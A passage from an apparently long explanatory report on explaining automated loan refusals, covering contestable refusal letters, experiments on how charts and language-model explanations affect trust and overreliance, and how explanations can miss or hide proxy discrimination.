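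The larger experiment is closer to the situation of someone who applies to one lender and gets one letter. But its participants were judging other people's refusals and could not appeal. Their sense of understanding a decision was only moderately related to whether they found it fair, with a correlation of 0.40, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation between judging the process fair and judging the outcome deserved was 0.69.

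Another experiment, described in *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025), compared the same four styles of explanation with a fifth based on an audit. The explanations generally improved understanding, but people's ratings of fairness depended more on whether the outcome was favourable than on the style of explanation.

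In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues (2023) asked 267 people about loan decisions, varying whether the decisions came with an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest the result. Explanations improved ratings of informational fairness (whether people thought they had received adequate information), while a way to contest the result improved ratings of procedural fairness (whether they thought the process was fair). The researchers found no evidence that human oversight affected either.

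So a good explanation does not seem to substitute for an appeal, even in how people feel about the decision. But these ratings can't show whether an appeal works, because participants responded to a description of one. A lender that promises a review but upholds every refusal without reconsidering it might get the same ratings as one that reviews cases properly.

Ratings can also change when the information stays the same. Kuehl and co-authors gave 200 people identical explanations for decisions made by an automated system and by a human, and the participants rated the automated system as fairer. In the questionnaire for *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021), which also concerns loans, people say whether they agree with statements such as "I understand the process by which the decision was made." An applicant could sincerely agree with that statement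 even if the letter they received was based on the wrong debt ratio.

Researchers could directly test whether people can challenge a decision by putting a wrong figure in some letters and counting how many participants find it and write an objection that a loan officer could act on. To test advice about what to do next time, Barocas and colleagues recommend keeping long-term records of what refused applicants did and which of them later succeeded. Asking people to rate a decision's fairness can't replace either of these methods.

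### Explanation or justification

Górski argues that technical explanations don't give people who object to a decision anything to argue against, and that lenders who rely on them to comply with the law are maintaining a "regulatory fiction". Górski draws on a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, meaning how someone reached a conclusion, and the context of justification, meaning the reasons with which they can defend it. A judge must set out the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, but isn't expected to record the brain activity that led to the ruling. A judge who relies on an expert can't simply report that the expert decided, and Górski wants banks that rely on credit scores to be held to the same standard.

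Górski notes that under the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, lenders must assess people on relevant and accurate information about their income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, and only as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The refused applicant could ask whether 12 months at an address is a financial circumstance at all. To answer, the lender would have to argue that time at address predicts repayment well enough to justify using it for this kind of loan, which even a carefully computed attribution of −9 doesn't show.

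Yurrita (2023) argues in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* that people who contest a decision need to know why the organisation built and deployed the system, as well as what produced their own result.

Research on explanation methods offers lenders little help with this. A systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber, described in SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), found that most academic work meant to connect law with explainable AI fails to do so. An earlier paper by the three and others, *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024), derives requirements for explanation methods from several areas of European law, including fiduciary duties, data protection and product liability.

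Other work describes a similar gap. *Position* (2026) used a language model to analyse 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 77 per cent proposed new methods, but only 11 per cent formally defined what an explanation should achieve. Papers from law or social science might differ. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) showed technical explanations to legal scholars, whose reactions ranged from scepticism to optimism. The study could not identify one method that complied with the GDPR.

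Sovrano and colleagues try to translate the AI Act's duties to explain into requirements for explanation methods. A legal expert on the team grouped the duties, and the researchers then recorded whether each required a method to be faithful, robust or simple. This helps a lender choose software, but it doesn't give a reason for using an applicant's address.

But a justification also needs facts, and for a complex model some of them can come only from technical work. Suppose the lender writes, "Your debts are too high for your income to support this loan." Anyone can understand that reason, but the neighbour with the same income and debts, who has lived next door for longer, got the loan. A counterfactual test that changed only the applicant's time at their address would show that the stated reason is at best incomplete. Without such a test, a lender could defend its decisions with acceptable-sounding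 reasons that had little influence on them.

Górski concedes part of this by suggesting that a language model could turn the output of explanation tools into a written justification. Because such models can invent facts, Górski would add logical rules that describe how the scoring system works. *A mapping of technical and legal desiderata of explanations*, by Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé, also connects technical requirements for explanations with legal ones.

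Górski is right that raw attributions are a poor basis for an objection. Some of the evidence comes from lawyers, who are not typical borrowers and who struggled with explanations that highlighted passages of text. But if trained lawyers need instructions to use such output, most applicants probably will too. The case for keeping technical explanations out of letters altogether is much weaker, since an applicant needs no training to use a statement like "about 55 thousand, if your debt payments stay the same."

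### Two letters about the same refusal

Everything in this letter is true, and it is still a poor one:

> We cannot offer you a loan. Our automated system identified these factors: time at address (−9), income (−5), debt ratio (−2). You would have passed with 44 more months at your address.

The letter doesn't give the figures the lender used, so an applicant couldn't tell if a clerk had mistyped their debt ratio. It also leaves out the baseline for the attributions, so the applicant can't tell that debt looks trivial only in comparison with the average applicant. Its only advice is to wait nearly four years. Someone who objects to the use of their address can't find out from the letter why the lender counts it or whom to write to.

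A better letter would read:

> We have refused your loan application because you scored 49, and we approve applications that score 60 or more. A computer worked out your score from three facts. Your payslips show an income of 40 thousand a year, and your application form shows debt payments of 14 thousand a year, which is 35 per cent of your income, and 12 months at your current address. If any of these is wrong, you can send us the correct figure and we will recalculate your score. You would have passed with an income of 55 thousand and the same debt payments, or with your present income and debt payments of 3 thousand a year. If you stay at your address for another year, an income of 44 thousand and debt payments of 8.8 thousand will be enough, but moving house would set your time at address back to zero. We will use today's scoring rules for you until the end of next year. We count time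 at address because borrowers who had moved recently missed more payments on our past loans. If you think this is unfair, or does not fit your circumstances, you can write to the lending manager, who did not handle your application and can overturn the decision. You will get a written answer to your points within 30 days.

The applicant can check the three figures against their own papers, and the sources show where a mistake could have arisen. The advice accounts for the link between income and the debt ratio, includes a mixed route that takes a year, and warns against the one move that would undo it. The promise to keep the same rules protects someone who spends that year paying off debts. The last paragraph gives the applicant a reason to dispute and a person who can change the result.

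The letter also reveals much of the formula. A lender that wants to disclose less could leave out one of the routes to approval, but it should keep the recorded figures and the reason for using the address. That reason is the hardest part to write honestly. If the lender has never checked whether recent movers miss more payments, it has no true reason to give, and the applicant would have good grounds to object.

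## How do charts and plain-language explanations affect trust?

The better letter would probably win more trust than the poor one. But a lender that had never checked whether recent movers miss more payments could send the same letter, and applicants would trust it just as much. More trust is good only if the lender and its model are trustworthy.

A useful explanation would help a loan officer rely on a model appropriately, following a good model more and a bad one less. An explanation that leads the officer to follow both more only raises trust, regardless of the model's quality. To tell these effects apart, researchers need to know when the model is wrong and observe what people do in those cases.

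### A model that fails every Black man

In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that nobody should trust. It predicts that Black men will fail the bar exam, the US test for becoming a lawyer, and that everyone else will pass. They used the records of 20,000 people who took the exam between 1991 and 1997. The records include each candidate's grades and class rank, but the model ignores these.

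This model is right about 93.7 per cent of the candidates, which is less impressive than it sounds, because 94.8 per cent of them passed and a rule that passed everybody would be right more often. Its results differ from that rule's only for Black men, against whom it discriminates, and it makes 11 more mistakes per 1,000 candidates. Most of the Black men it fails must therefore have passed in reality.

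Correll and colleagues asked 83 people online to judge whether each of eight candidates would pass, with the model's prediction in view. They divided the participants into three groups, each with a different display:

- The plainest display gave the candidate's profile, the prediction and the name of the prestigious university whose computer scientists had supposedly built the system.
- The second added figures on the model's accuracy.
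- The fullest also had charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of three similar candidates, with their exam results.

The researchers deliberately added correct information about the candidates and the model's accuracy that wouldn't help anyone judge whether the model was fair. For the three similar candidates, they gave the real exam results instead of the model's predictions, because showing the predictions would have made it easier to notice that the model failed every Black man. They also left out any ranking of the inputs by importance, because it would have exposed the model's reliance on race and gender.

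People with the fullest display agreed with the model 82.6 per cent of the time, compared with 69.5 per cent in the other two groups. They wrongly followed the model in 89.3 per cent of errors, the study's measure of overreliance, compared with 75.3 per cent for the others. Their average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 for people with the plainest display. The group with the fullest display was also more satisfied with the explanation.

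The results on fairness are weaker. On a scale from 1 to 7, people with the plainest display rated the model's fairness across races at 3.9, and both other groups rated it at 4.8. The groups did not differ significantly on three further questions, about gender bias, bias in general and ethics. In their written comments, 12 of the 28 people with the plainest display mentioned problems with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody worked out the rule, and one participant wrote, "It's fair in that it has no racial or gender bias."

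Each group had fewer than 30 people, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain. The model is also deliberately extreme. A real lender is more likely to use a proxy such as time at address, which would be harder to spot than a rule about Black men. No group saw an explanation that revealed the rule, so the experiment can't show how people would have reacted to one. It does show that people can trust a terrible model more after reading accurate statements about it.

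### Clear models and missed mistakes

Earlier experiments had already given reasons to doubt that more information improves judgement. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a weighted formula much like the lender's. Some saw the formula and others saw only its prediction. The formula used either two or eight inputs, but the researchers chose apartments for which both versions almost always gave the same answer.

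People who saw the two-input model's formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so in that sense they understood it. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-input model without seeing its formula. Following the predictions more closely would have helped them, because the model was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The loan formula has the same kind of fault, since it gives 150 points for fifty years in one house. Both faults are visible in the formulas, but a person has to notice that a case is strange before looking for them.

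Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the details of the formula were taking up people's attention. In a later experiment they added a note pointing out unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. These results do little to weaken Rudin's case for readable models, because the participants were making one estimate after another, while a developer or regulator can spend a week studying a formula and fix a fault for everyone.

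Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, compared eight studies that had seemed to show explanations improving decisions. In all eight, the model did better alone than with a human. For example, people looking for fake hotel reviews were right 51.1 per cent of the time on their own and 74.6 per cent with a model's help, but the model alone was right 87.0 per cent of the time. This is a weakness in the studies because, when the model is more accurate than the people using it, anything that makes them defer to it more will seem to improve their decisions.

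Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks in which the model and the people were about equally accurate. They asked 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beer and books were positive, or to answer questions from the US law school admission test. People working with the model did better than either alone, but explanations gave no significant benefit over showing how confident the model was. The explanations often made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

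Explaining the second most likely answer whenever the model was unsure may have moved people's agreement with the model in the right direction, but it did not significantly improve their accuracy.

### Empty explanations and too much information

If people mostly respond to being given a reason, an empty explanation might work as well as a real one. This idea comes from a psychology experiment at a library copying machine. When a researcher asked to go first with a few pages, 60 per cent of people agreed. When the researcher added "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, 93 per cent agreed. When the researcher gave a real reason, being in a rush, 94 per cent agreed.

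In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) compared real and empty explanations in a diet app. Thirty people used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and for lunch it recommended a salad. Ten people got no explanations. Ten got empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten got real ones, which described how the app used the mother's details and how certain its recommendations were. Nobody without explanations chose the salad, but four people in each of the other two groups did. Both groups with explanations also tended to report more trust than the group without.

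Each group had ten people, all with a background in computing, so the study can only suggest an effect. One of the supposedly empty explanations also contained a promise that the mother would get the best result from the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm", which may have led some people to choose the salad.

Other results are mixed. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes a study in which people agreed with an AI classifier much more often when it gave empty explanations than when it gave none. But in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, people judged whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and fewer followed the AI when it came with plausible but bogus explanations. Participants tended to go with their own intuition. People may resist a bad explanation more easily on a subject where they already have opinions.

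A poor explanation can also make people trust a good model too little. In an image-classification experiment in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), people significantly underestimated the system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human, regardless of the accuracy they had observed.

Asking people whether they like an explanation will not reveal whether it is empty. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compared empty and useful explanations for people learning to solve chess puzzles. The two groups were about equally satisfied with the explanations and rated their explanatory power similarly, but the group given useful explanations scored significantly higher on the puzzles.

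More information can reduce trust as well as raise it, especially among people who have just had bad news. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) studied 103 people on an online course whose essays other students had graded. An algorithm adjusted the grades for harsh or careless graders. Some people saw only their final grade, some also read how the adjustment worked, and some saw both of these and their original grades. Kizilcec combined their answers to questions about trust into a score from 0 to 6.

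| What people saw | Trust when the grade was lower than expected | Trust when the grade was about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Final grade and how the adjustment worked | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| The same, plus the original grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Explaining the procedure to people who were disappointed raised their trust to the level of those who weren't, but showing them the original grades lowered it again. Kizilcec concluded that designers who want trust should avoid giving too little or too much information. The groups were small, so the exact scores matter less than the pattern.

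But the experiment can't show which level of trust was right. A student who sees that three classmates gave the same essay very different grades has good reason to doubt the system. A refused loan applicant is in a similar position. A lender following Kizilcec's advice might explain its procedure but leave out the recorded figures. The applicant with the mistyped debt ratio would then trust the refusal more and never find the mistake.

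### Charts, text or both

Software for feature attribution usually draws one of three charts. A bar chart comparing the refused applicant with the average applicant would have separate bars for −9, −5 and −2. A waterfall chart would start at the average score of 65 and step down to 60, 58 and then 49. A force plot would put the contributions end to end along a single line from 65 to 49.

Waterfall charts and force plots are meant to show clearly that the contributions add up. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, which reports two experiments with 546 people. The researchers gave participants a quiz about predicted house prices instead of only asking how well they understood. The quiz covered how much each input mattered, whether it raised or lowered the price, and how the contributions added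 up. People did equally well with bar charts and waterfall charts, even though the quiz tested how contributions add up, which waterfall charts emphasise. Force plots seemed to be worse. People's skills and experience did not affect these results.

A lender that wants a chart should therefore probably use the plain bars. It still needs to label the baseline, because even data scientists misread charts whose axes lack that label.

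Adding text to a chart often helps, but readers differ in how much they want. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) compared a chart alone, a chart with general text and a chart with text fitted to the case. Lay people found the fitted text most helpful, and some valued having it in their native language. Doctors wanted the text to be concise. The results come from ratings and interviews about how understandable the explanations seemed, so they show what people prefer.

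*Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted Decision-making* (2024) describes an experiment in which 375 people judged whether statements were credible. They were more accurate with explanations than without. Text, audio, and graphics combined with either worked better than graphics alone. But words may suit judging statements better than comparing three numbers.

A sentence can give the refused applicant all the information in the bar chart: "Compared with our average applicant, who scores 65, you lost 9 points for time at your address, 5 for income and 2 for your debt ratio." A loan officer who reads fifty files a day might prefer the chart, with that sentence underneath the first few times.

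### Explanations written by language models

Lenders can now have a language model write such sentences. The language model describes the output of a separate scoring model rather than explaining its own decisions, and it may write something fluent that the numbers don't support. Given −9 for time at address, it might write, "Your recent move suggests that you will struggle to repay."

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested how people respond to plain-language explanations of charts. They showed 128 people charts from seven scenarios, including credit risk and faulty circuit boards. Everyone saw each chart both with and without an explanation written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. On five-point scales, the explanations raised people's self-rated understanding of the predictive model from 3.61 to 3.96 and their trust in its prediction from 3.76 to 4.01.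 The gains were largest among people who seldom used explanation tools. They were slightly larger in an earlier test with 63 people and an older language model, so the newer model doesn't seem to have increased the effect.

People may have understood the charts better, but the experiment can't confirm this because it didn't require anyone to answer a question about what the charts meant. It also didn't measure whether people would follow a wrong prediction. Some people may have skimmed the text, since adding six short passages did not reliably increase the time they spent on the page.

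The text also came close to advertising, because Truss and colleagues had told the language model to mention relevant improvements in accuracy and to support the idea of people and AI working together. In the circuit-board scenario, people who were given the text read that charts of this kind had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82 to 93 per cent, a figure that people who saw only the chart did not get. Perceived understanding rose more in this scenario than in any other, though the differences between scenarios could be due to chance. A fairer test would give both groups the same facts about performance.

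Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested whether written explanations help judges with five tasks. A language model turned SHAP values into short explanations of predictions about a household's electricity use. Explanations of this kind had scored highly for clarity and plausibility in earlier work. In one task, judges estimated how far off each prediction was. They were right 41.7 per cent of the time when they had the SHAP values and the prediction model's error figures, and 39.2 per cent when they also had the written explanation. The explanations didn't improve accuracy in the other four tasks either. When the inputs were unlike anything in the training data, judges who had the explanations seemed less likely to flag the prediction as unreliable.

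However, Lukassen and colleagues used language models as the judges in these experiments, in place of readers without expertise, and nobody knows how well the results apply to people. They also report that text made the judges more confident whatever it contained, although adding text to the figures did not raise confidence significantly in the first task. The experiments are more useful for planning tests with people than as evidence of how people would respond.

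In the most relevant experiment on people, reported in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 participants to decide whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, using 11 facts about each. Participants first decided alone, then saw a model's advice and could change their minds. The model was right 70 per cent of the time.

One group got the advice without any explanation. Another got a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP charts and counterfactuals. Two groups got the same explanations through a chat with fixed options, and one of these chats directed people back to the reasons they had given for their first decision. The last group could type any question to a chat system built on the language model GPT-4.

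| Explanation | Switched to the model's answer when it was right and they were wrong | Kept their own answer when they were right and the model was wrong | Final accuracy | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 |
| Chat with fixed options | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 |
| Chat about their own reasons | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 |
| Language-model chat | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 |

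Every kind of explanation made people follow the model more, including when it was wrong. With the language-model chat, people who had been right at first almost always gave in to bad advice. They also took nearly three times as long as the group without explanations, and the differences in final accuracy were not significant.

He and colleagues measured understanding separately by asking people for the three facts that mattered most to their decision and comparing the answers with the SHAP ranking. People with the language-model chat did worse on this than people with any other kind of explanation. The researchers' tests found no significant advantage in understanding for chat over the dashboard, although the paper's summary mentions one. People who reported more understanding and more trust were also more likely to over-rely on the model. The researchers attributed this to an illusion of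 explanatory depth, the belief that you understand something in more detail than you do.

The participants were not loan officers, and the researchers added the language-model group after planning the rest of the experiment. GPT-4 is now old, and a newer system might describe the charts more accurately. But an accurate description can still persuade people to accept a wrong prediction, as the bar exam experiment showed. Until its own tests show otherwise, a lender that gives its officers a chat assistant should assume the officers will overrule the model less often.

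### Design choices the evidence supports

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports large randomised experiments in which people's trust depended on both the accuracy they were told about and the accuracy they saw for themselves. A display that gives an accuracy figure should therefore put the result of a simple rule beside it. If 95 of every 100 past borrowers repaid, a model that is right about 94 of every 100 makes more mistakes than approving everyone would. Correll and colleagues did not try adding the 94.8 per cent to their display, so it is unknown how many people would have drawn the right conclusion.

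For loans, one accuracy figure is not enough even with a comparison, because approving someone who defaults may cost the lender far more than refusing someone who would have repaid. The display should show these two kinds of mistake separately. It should also state that the lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

Designers can decide what to leave out by asking whether an item would look different if the model were bad. A university's name and a chart of the applicant's income would look the same beside any model, so designers can leave them out. Results from a test on last year's loans would differ, as would the model's predictions for similar applicants, which Correll and colleagues hid for that reason.

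The display should also flag unusual cases, because doing so helped people catch the overpriced apartment. For someone who has lived in the same house for fifty years, it could read, "600 months at address, far outside the usual range. The score may be unreliable." An officer who saw only the 150 points might think the applicant was excellent.

Having officers write down their own judgement before they see the score may help. In the apartment experiments, people who saw the formula were better at correcting its mistakes when they had made their own estimates first, though this compares separate experiments. But everyone in He and colleagues' loan experiment also decided alone first, and many still gave up correct answers. Writing down a judgement is probably not enough if a persuasive explanation follows it.

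Finally, the lender should test the display on the people who will use it, with questions that have right answers. For instance, it could ask officers whether the refused applicant would pass after paying off all debts, with income and time at address unchanged. The correct answer is yes, because the score would rise from 49 to 63. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) uses a harder test. People see three models that make the same decisions but come with different explanations, and have to pick the most accurate model. Eiband and colleagues recommend including a group that gets an empty explanation, so researchers can separate the effect of the content from the effect of getting any explanation at all.

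The lender also needs to count how often officers reject wrong scores. It could give them 20 old files, including 6 with scores that are wrong because of a mistake such as the mistyped debt ratio. Suppose that with the old display, officers accept 12 of the 14 correct scores and reject 3 of the 6 wrong ones, for a total of 15 good decisions. With a new display, they accept all 14 correct scores but reject only 1 of the wrong ones. They would probably report more trust in the model, but they would still have made 15 good decisions.

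## Can an explanation reveal discrimination?

A loan officer who catches every mistyped debt ratio can still miss discrimination, because a formula can deny credit to one group even when every file is correct. Suppose half the lender's applicants belong to group X and half to group Y. The groups have the same incomes and debt ratios, but people in Y have moved house more recently.

| | Group X | Group Y |
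|---|---|---|
| Average income (thousands) | 50 | 50 |
| Average debt ratio (%) | 30 | 30 |
| Average months at address | 64 | 32 |
| Average score | 69 | 61 |
| Approved out of 100 applicants | 60 | 42 |

At a quarter of a point per month, the 32-month difference puts Y an average of 8 points behind X. Dividing Y's approval rate by X's gives 0.70. Lenders call this figure the adverse impact ratio, and a ratio of 1 means equal approval rates.

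The refused applicant who scored 49 belongs to Y. The lender's letter truthfully gives time at address as the main reason, using the average applicant as the baseline. Someone in X with the same income and debts, and 12 months at their address, also scores 49 and gets the same letter. If the two compare letters, they find no sign of unequal treatment, because the lender treated them identically. The groups differ only in how many of their members get such a letter.

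Even with all the letters, an investigator needs to know how many people in each group applied, including those who got the loan and never received a letter. The lender refused 40 of the 100 applicants from X and 58 of the 100 from Y. If 145 people from Y had applied, 58 refusals would have been 40 per cent of them, the same rate as in X.

Even the complete formula doesn't show the gap between the groups, because the same weights would produce equal average scores if both groups had lived at their addresses equally long. But someone who knows that each month at an address adds a quarter of a point and that, according to a census, people in Y move more often can infer that Y probably loses points and ask the lender for its approval rates. An explanation can give good reason for suspicion, which figures for each group can then confirm or dispel.

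The group figures have a limit too, since they don't show whether the lender is justified in using time at address. Suppose recent movers in both groups missed payments twice as often as other borrowers on past loans. The lender then has an argument for the input. Suppose instead that recent movers in Y repaid as reliably as anyone, perhaps because many of them move for seasonal work. The formula would then be penalising them for something that says nothing about their own risk. The letters and the table would be the same in both cases, so only repayment records for each group can separate them. (The law has its own tests for when such a gap is unlawful.)

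### A zero for race

Suppose the developer adds a column for group membership to the loan model and gives it a weight of zero. The attribution for group is then 0 for every applicant, whatever the baseline, but group Y still scores 8 points lower on average because time at address acts as a proxy for group membership.

This mistake appears in published research. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, reviewed 175 articles that link explanation to fairness, and found that some treat a low attribution for a protected characteristic as a guarantee of equal approval rates. They reply that a low attribution is neither sufficient nor necessary for equal rates. The loan model shows why it isn't sufficient. To see why it isn't necessary, suppose the lender adds 8 points to the score of everyone in Y. Both groups now average 69, but group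 membership has an attribution of +4 for each person in Y and −4 for each person in X. An auditor who looked only for a zero would pass the formula with the gap and fail the one without it. (US lenders generally may not use race in this way, even to close a gap.)

Another common check changes the recorded race, leaves everything else alone and looks for a change in the decision. This can catch a model that uses race directly, which matters for disparate treatment. It can't catch bias that comes through the address input, because it leaves the 12 months unchanged. In effect, it assumes that the applicant would have lived in the same place for as long had they been a member of X. Deck and colleagues also cite a deeper objection from Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who argue that many facts these tests treat as effects of sex are part of what sex means in a society. On their view, changing sex "alone"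 may not be coherent.

Considering a model fair because it ignores race also involves a moral assumption. Deck and colleagues, following Binns, point out that this view attributes differences between groups to personal choices. If people in Y move often because landlords evict them more readily, their shorter time at an address doesn't result from personal choices, and the assumption is false for that feature.

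Ignoring group membership can even make a model less fair. Deck and colleagues give the example of college admissions tests, which richer students can afford to prepare for and retake. The same test score may then predict different college results in different groups, and a model without data on group membership will apply the majority's pattern to everyone.

Deck and colleagues' review sorts the alleged benefits of explanation into seven claims. The broadest is that explanation helps achieve fairness in general. The others are that it lets people report unfairness, find its sources, reduce it, judge it for themselves or act on their own idea of fairness, and that it makes decisions seem fairer. The review found many of these claims vague about which kind of fairness they meant and poorly matched to what the methods can do. For example, a table of approval rates can reveal a gap between groups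 without any explanation method. Deck and colleagues don't reject explanation, but they want anyone who makes such a claim to name the method, the kind of fairness, who benefits and how the method produces that benefit.

Several studies show that explanations of a discriminatory model can be made to hide the discrimination, so a lender's own explanations can't prove that it doesn't discriminate.

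### Explanations that fit one group better

An explanation can also hide part of a gap in approval rates by accident. Suppose an auditor studies a readable imitation of the lender's model. The real model approves 60 of 100 people in X and 42 of 100 in Y. The imitation refuses 2 people in X whom the real model approves, and approves 10 in Y whom the real model refuses, so it approves 58 and 52. Although it agrees with the real model on 188 of 200 people, a fidelity of 94 per cent, it shows a gap of 6 percentage points when the real gap is 18.

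Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, proved the general rule:

gap in the imitation − gap in the model = average error for X − average error for Y

In the example, the left side is 6 − 18 and the right side is −2 − 10, and both equal −12. The equation can be proved by writing each output of the imitation as the model's output plus an error, averaging these within each group, and subtracting one group's average from the other's. Even frequent errors therefore leave the gap intact if their average is the same in both groups, but a few errors can distort it badly if they all favour one group.

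The researchers then measured how much fidelity differs in practice between groups defined by sex or race. They used records on income, bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. For each dataset, they trained a neural network and a simpler weighted formula, then explained both with LIME, SHAP and two kinds of readable model that imitate the original.

When LIME explained the neural networks, its fidelity for the worst-served group was 21.4 percentage points below the average on the bar exam records, 6.9 points below on the income records, and less than 1 point below on the other two datasets. For the weighted formulas, the shortfall was never more than 2 points, probably because LIME also fits a weighted formula, so it matches them better. The two kinds of readable imitation had shortfalls of up to 13.5 points, with the largest also on the bar exam records.

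SHAP had no gap between groups when it used every input. Its attributions then add up exactly to the model's score for each person, so by this measure it can't fit one group worse than another. Gaps appeared when the researchers explained the model with only some of its inputs, as people often do to keep an explanation short, and grew as the number of inputs fell.

The minority group did not always get the worst explanations, so nobody can know in advance which group a tool will serve badly. The researchers found no reliable fix. Training LIME to give more weight to the cases it got wrong reduced the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets, but using equal numbers from each group to train a readable imitation of the model mostly didn't help. Making the underlying model fairer cut one gap on the bar exam records from 7.4 points to 0.8, but the fairer model was easy to imitate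 because it predicted a pass for more than 99 per cent of people.

A lender buying an explanation tool should ask for its fidelity in each group, because the average can be high even when one group gets much worse explanations. To measure this, the lender or vendor has to know or estimate which group each applicant belongs to.

In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) describe a different problem, where the outcomes are equal but the reasoning isn't. They imagine two approved loan applicants who are identical except for their group. The model counts debt more heavily against one of them and gives the other more credit for income. An explanation can show this difference, which a table of approval rates would miss.

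But Popoola and Sheppard also argue that post hoc methods are "structurally incapable" of certifying that a process is fair. They reason that this kind of fairness depends on what would happen if someone's group were different, which records of what did happen can't show without assumptions about causes. Their claim is too strong if the question is only whether the model uses the group column, because anyone with access can change that entry and run the model again. They are right about the harder question of how belonging to Y affected the other entries in the file, since no explanation of the loan model can show why people in Y move more often.

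### Equally accurate models, different reasons

A lender usually has more than one good model to choose from. Suppose a second formula predicts repayment as well as the first but gives only an eighth of a point for each month at the address. It makes up for this with another input, on which X and Y have the same average and the refused applicant is also average. The gap between the groups' average scores falls from 8 points to 4. Compared with the average applicant, the refused applicant now loses 4.5 points for time at address instead of 9, and still loses 5 for income. If the pass mark and the average score stay the same, the lender still refuses the loan, but the main reason in the letter changes from time at address to income.

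Researchers call this model multiplicity. The best evidence of it in lending comes from *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a study by researchers at Stanford and the non-profit research organisation FinRegLab. They used US credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017 to build four models that predict default: a logistic regression (a standard weighted formula), a small neural network, a model made of many decision trees and a large neural network. The last two used hundreds of inputs. Seven technology companies then applied their explanation tools to the models, and the researchers also applied free tools such as LIME and SHAP.

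The researchers used the same tool to find the four main reasons why each model would refuse the same applicants. With one common way of ranking SHAP values, the two complex models shared 30 per cent of their reasons. Every other pair of models shared less, down to 2 per cent. With LIME, no pair shared more than 17 per cent. Some of this disagreement is probably superficial, because the records list similar facts, such as payments 30, 60 and 90 days late, as separate inputs. The simpler models were also less accurate, so only the two complex ones come close to being equally good alternatives.

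Those two models also had different gaps between groups on one common measure, the adverse impact ratio. The researchers had no record of anyone's race, so they estimated who belonged to a racial or ethnic minority. They set each model's pass mark so that its predicted default rate among approved borrowers was 5 per cent. The ratio was then 0.73 for the decision trees and 0.81 for the large neural network, which was almost as accurate. But the models were nearly the same, at 0.57 and 0.55, on another common measure, which divides the difference between the groups' average predicted risk by the spread of predictions. Whether the neural network is clearly fairer therefore depends partly on the measure and the pass mark.

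An explanation of the model a lender chose does not describe the other models it could have chosen. A perfect explanation might show the refused applicant exactly how the formula produced 49 without showing that an equally accurate formula would have halved the gap between the groups.

### Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) question whether common explanation methods can even show that a single decision was a mistake. They judge a decision by the decision maker's own standards. A lender, for example, wants to lend to people who will repay. It can't know who they are, so it sets a threshold for how likely repayment must be. A refusal is wrong in the strongest sense if the person would have repaid. It is wrong in a weaker sense if the person's true chance of repaying,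 given the facts the lender uses, was above the threshold but the model estimated it to be below.

People usually look for such mistakes by comparing an explanation with common sense. One such rule is that very similar people should get the same decision, and a counterfactual explanation can reveal that a lender has broken it. Suppose two applicants each have an income of 40 thousand and a debt ratio of 35 per cent. The one who has been at the same address for 55 months scores 59.75 and is refused, while the one with 56 months scores 60 and gets the loan. If the two should be treated alike, one of the decisions is wrong. But the lender's mistake may have been to approve the second applicant, in which case the first has no claim to a loan.

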